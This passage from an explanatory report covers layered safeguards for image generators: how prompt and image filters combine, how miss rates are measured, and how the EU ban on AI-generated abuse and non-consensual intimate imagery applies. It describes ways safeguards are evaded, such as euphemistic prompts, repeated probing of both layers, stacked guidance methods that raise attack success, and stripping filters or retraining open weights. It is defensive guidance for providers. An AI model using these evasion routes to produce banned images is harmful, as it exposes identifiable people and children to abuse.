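| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.25% | 7.8% |

If a service receives a million requests and 1% are forbidden, the fourth overlapping check would stop another 125 forbidden requests but wrongly refuse about 18,600 more permitted ones. That is a bad trade for most policies, though a provider might accept it to block child sexual abuse material.

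The errors of real filters can be close to independent. In Zhang, Liang and colleagues' test on harmful combinations of harmless things, the prompt filter NSFW-T missed 17% of the harmful cases and the image filter Q16 missed 47%. Together they missed 8%, the rate expected from independent errors, probably because NSFW-T checks only the prompt and Q16 only the image. But the combination kept all of NSFW-T's false alarms, and choosing the other layers well can't recover the permitted requests that such a filter blocks.

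The assumption that the two checks' errors are independent holds better for ordinary users than for attackers. An attacker who can see which requests fail will search for the few that get past both checks, and may find one however rare they are. A calculated miss rate of 1% therefore has to be confirmed by attacking the complete system.

### Choosing layers that fail differently

Two checks are more likely to fail together if they rely on the same evidence or the same trained network. Latent Guard and the original SafeGuider use CLIP's text vectors, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses CLIP's image vectors. If CLIP represents a type of scene poorly, a prompt check and an image check built on it could both miss that scene. NudeNet or a vision-language model would probably complement a CLIP-based prompt filter better than the safety checker would.

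It helps to identify the requests that defeat each safeguard, then pair it with another that stops them. When euphemisms or innocent prompts such as "japanese body" get past a prompt filter, an image filter can catch any unsafe images that result. A body-part detector can find small details that the safety checker misses, and an image check covers uploads that get around an edit to the model's weights.

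Combining internal safeguards is less predictable than adding filters. An extra filter can only block more requests and leaves the other checks unchanged, whereas an extra guidance method changes the computation that the first method was designed for. When Park and colleagues added CASG to SAFREE, attacks succeeded much more often than with SAFREE alone. Prompt rewriting can cause a similar problem because later checks then run on the altered prompt. The prompt filter should therefore check both the user's original prompt and the rewritten one.

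A provider that adds an image filter to an edited model also has to measure the filter's miss rate on the forbidden pictures that the model still produces. These pictures may be less explicit or badly drawn, and a filter that works on ordinary explicit pictures may miss them more often than its published miss rate suggests.

Measuring the combined miss rate of two layers of safeguards requires a large set of prompts. If the first layer misses 10% of 1,000 forbidden requests, only 100 remain to test the second. If the second layer then misses 10 of those, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%, which puts the combined rate between about 0.6% and 1.7%. A provider that wants a more precise estimate has to start with several thousand forbidden requests, or use an attack program to generate more that get past the first layer.

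Tests of complete systems are the best guide to what users experience, but they seldom show which layer produced the result. *OVERT*'s comparison of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and through the programming interface partly addresses this problem. A provider can compare layers more carefully by running the same prompts with each layer switched off in turn. It can then remove any layer that affects neither the number of forbidden pictures nor the number of wrongful refusals.

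### What the EU ban requires

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids a provider from putting a system on the market if the system is intended to make such material. It also forbids this if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or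 others report. A person or business that merely uses a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as examples of safeguards for complying with the ban, without ranking them. Recitals explain a law but aren't binding on their own. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider therefore needs test results as well as a list of safeguards.

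The choice of safeguard could still depend on what counts as a "significant" technical modification, which neither the article nor the recital defines. Under the recital, providers have to allow for foreseeable ways of getting round a safeguard that don't require one. Taking a filter out of public code is arguably a small change, while retraining the weights looks more like a large one. If the authorities agree, an open release protected only by a filter would be in a weaker legal position than one with edited weights or cleaned data. The European Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers can't yet rely on any one reading.

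Opinions differ on how much to require of developers of open models. Before the law passed, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly reflects this view. Under the recital, corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system, and open-source release is a factor to consider. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that the rules should also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appear in deepfake pornography or have some association with it online. They also note that the strongest EU duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU.

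The legal definition also affects testing, because the recital counts exposed female breasts as intimate parts. A safeguard could get a perfect score under Kil and colleagues' rubric, which tolerates topless figures, and still allow banned pictures. The ban is narrower than a typical nudity filter in other ways. It excludes cartoonish pictures, pictures of people whom nobody could identify and pictures made with the person's explicit consent. It also doesn't cover gore.

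Neither an edit nor a classifier can detect consent, because it isn't visible in a picture. A service that allows no realistic nudity can avoid the question by blocking all of it. A service meant for making intimate pictures needs a reliable way to collect and prove consent, which the recital also calls for, and it has to do this outside the generator.

According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU's AI Office generally enforces the ban for systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also covers systems built into very large platforms, while national authorities supervise most of the rest. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a Politico report that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, and that Austria, Belgium and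 Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators.

The article doesn't name hosting platforms. Whether a platform counts as the provider of an app that someone else uploaded may depend on how much of the app it runs and controls. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, can also apply to companies that distribute such apps. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used that law to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent undressing apps from spreading.

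### A decision table

| | Company serving its own model | Developer releasing open weights | Platform hosting other people's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays in force | Filters, guidance, edits and account limits | Cleaned data and edits, until someone retrains the weights | Tests and filters that the platform runs itself |
| Who can switch safeguards off | Only the company | Anyone with the files can remove filters and guidance, or retrain edited weights | An app's developer can leave out its filters, and anyone who downloads a model can change it |
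| First choice | A prompt filter and an image filter that rely on different evidence | Data cleaning when training from scratch, and an edit to the denoiser before the first release | An automatic test of every image app before listing, with an image filter for those that fail |
| Useful addition | Guidance or a low-damage edit for harms that the filters miss, and human review of appeals | An image filter that is on by default | Repeated tests at random, and quick removal after reports |
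| Most important test | Attacks on the complete system, along with permitted prompts close to the policy's boundary | Brief retraining of the edited weights, and generation from uploaded pictures | Plain forbidden requests to each app, repeated after every change to its code |
| Main remaining risk | Users who keep trying until a request gets past every layer | One person publishes a retrained copy | Users download a model or upload a banned one again |
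| Position under the EU ban | Needs adequate safeguards, and must correct misuse | Needs adequate safeguards that withstand simple changes, with corrections that are reasonable for an open release | Unclear for apps that others upload, with possible further duties under the Digital Services Act |
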